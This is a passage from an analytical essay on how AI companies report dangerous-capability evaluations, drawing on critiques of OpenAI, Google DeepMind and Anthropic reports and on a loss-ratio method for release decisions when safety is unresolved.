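Stein-Perlman's main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) is that the companies rarely explained how their results showed that their models weren't dangerous. He is not mainly claiming that the models were dangerous. Poor elicitation also weakened the reports, but even a reader who accepted every score could not have answered the fifth question above.

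His examples from biology cover three companies. OpenAI's model o3 approached the ceiling on one of four tests and equalled or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged it just short of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and didn't explain what kept it below that threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities and reported six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared one of its tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, it stated that the new models were below that test's threshold and didn't mention the earlier warning.

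The criticism is weaker for Google DeepMind's hacking results. Stein-Perlman accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest the company's conclusion, although it gave no threshold. One reader replied that very high thresholds are defensible because the tests leave out the long-term memory and continuous learning that real projects demand. That is a reasonable linking assumption, but the companies should have stated and defended it themselves. None of them replied in the discussion under the post.

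Some of the 2026 documents address part of the complaint. Anthropic now names the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 and publishes the scale its experts used. OpenAI gives its definition of Critical beside the evidence, though its task was easier this time because it was arguing that a capability was present. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would require more, including which results would have changed the conclusion.

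Progress has been uneven. In April 2026, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and said it revealed relatively little. He also objected that Anthropic's autonomy tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish between models, which left the company relying on impressions. These are one commentator's judgements, but both concern things a reader can check.

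Counts are the simplest thing to check. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025, and found only one measured outcome with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures reported how far the outcomes of related prompts depended on one another. Kaur doesn't name the one outcome, but the Claude 2 figure of 4 flagged prompts in 328 fits the description. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it can't show whether reports from 2026 are better.

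Companies can publish exact counts when they want to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 at cutting a web application's loading times, so a reader can calculate that its success rate on that task is at least about 89%, at 95% confidence. The safety results in the card's summary include phrases such as "slightly lower" and "broadly comparable", which don't let a reader calculate a bound.

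### Deciding when the claim is unresolved

A developer whose report concludes "not established" still has to decide whether to release the model. One could object that careful claim levels are therefore unnecessary, since the developer will have to act as if the answer were yes or no.

A company can act on a guess without reporting it as a finding. Under Srivastava's rules, the possible decisions are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. A manager may make an exception to a rule, with a recorded reason, a named approver and an expiry date, but the exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. If the company changes "unresolved" to "safe" because it has decided to release, the next team will read "safe" as a test result and rely on it.

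An uninformative test leaves the danger as probable as it was before, so "unresolved" doesn't mean safe. If there was an even chance that a model could do serious harm and the test turns out to have been broken, the chance is still even. "Unresolved" doesn't mean dangerous either, since every model has countless untested properties and no company could settle them all before releasing a product. How much an open question should restrict a release depends on what would happen if the answer were bad.

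Kaur's loss ratio *L* is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. When *L* is 10, release is the better choice only if the probability that the model is unsafe is at most about 9%. When *L* is 100, the limit is about 1%.

Suppose that a model counts as unsafe if it is as good as the control at breaking into the practice server, and that there was a 50% chance of this before the test. If there is again a 5% chance that the test cannot bring out the ability, a null lowers the probability that the model is unsafe to about 4.8%. The laboratory can then release the model if *L* is 10 but not if it is 100, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't change that.

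If "unsafe" instead means succeeding on just 1% of attempts, the same 50 failures lower the probability only from 50% to about 38%, and neither value of *L* would permit release. So the same null, with the same bound, can be enough for one decision and nearly useless for another.

If safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from an unsafe model, *L* falls from 100 to 10 and the laboratory can release at 4.8% after all. But the decision then depends on the 90% figure, which has its own claim level. Someone has to test the safeguards, with counts and a control, before relying on that figure.

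Companies already make decisions of this kind. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, and released it under the stricter protections designed for that possibility. In August 2026, OpenAI responded to its own "cannot rule out" finding by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security requirements and monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. Such caution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate work at first, including work by people who defend computer systems.

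Anthropic's wording for CB-1 is a good model for reporting such a decision. The company acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold. It also states that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having these capabilities and applies the same protections. Readers can tell from the word "treated" that this is a decision, and from the stated uncertainty how much the company knows.
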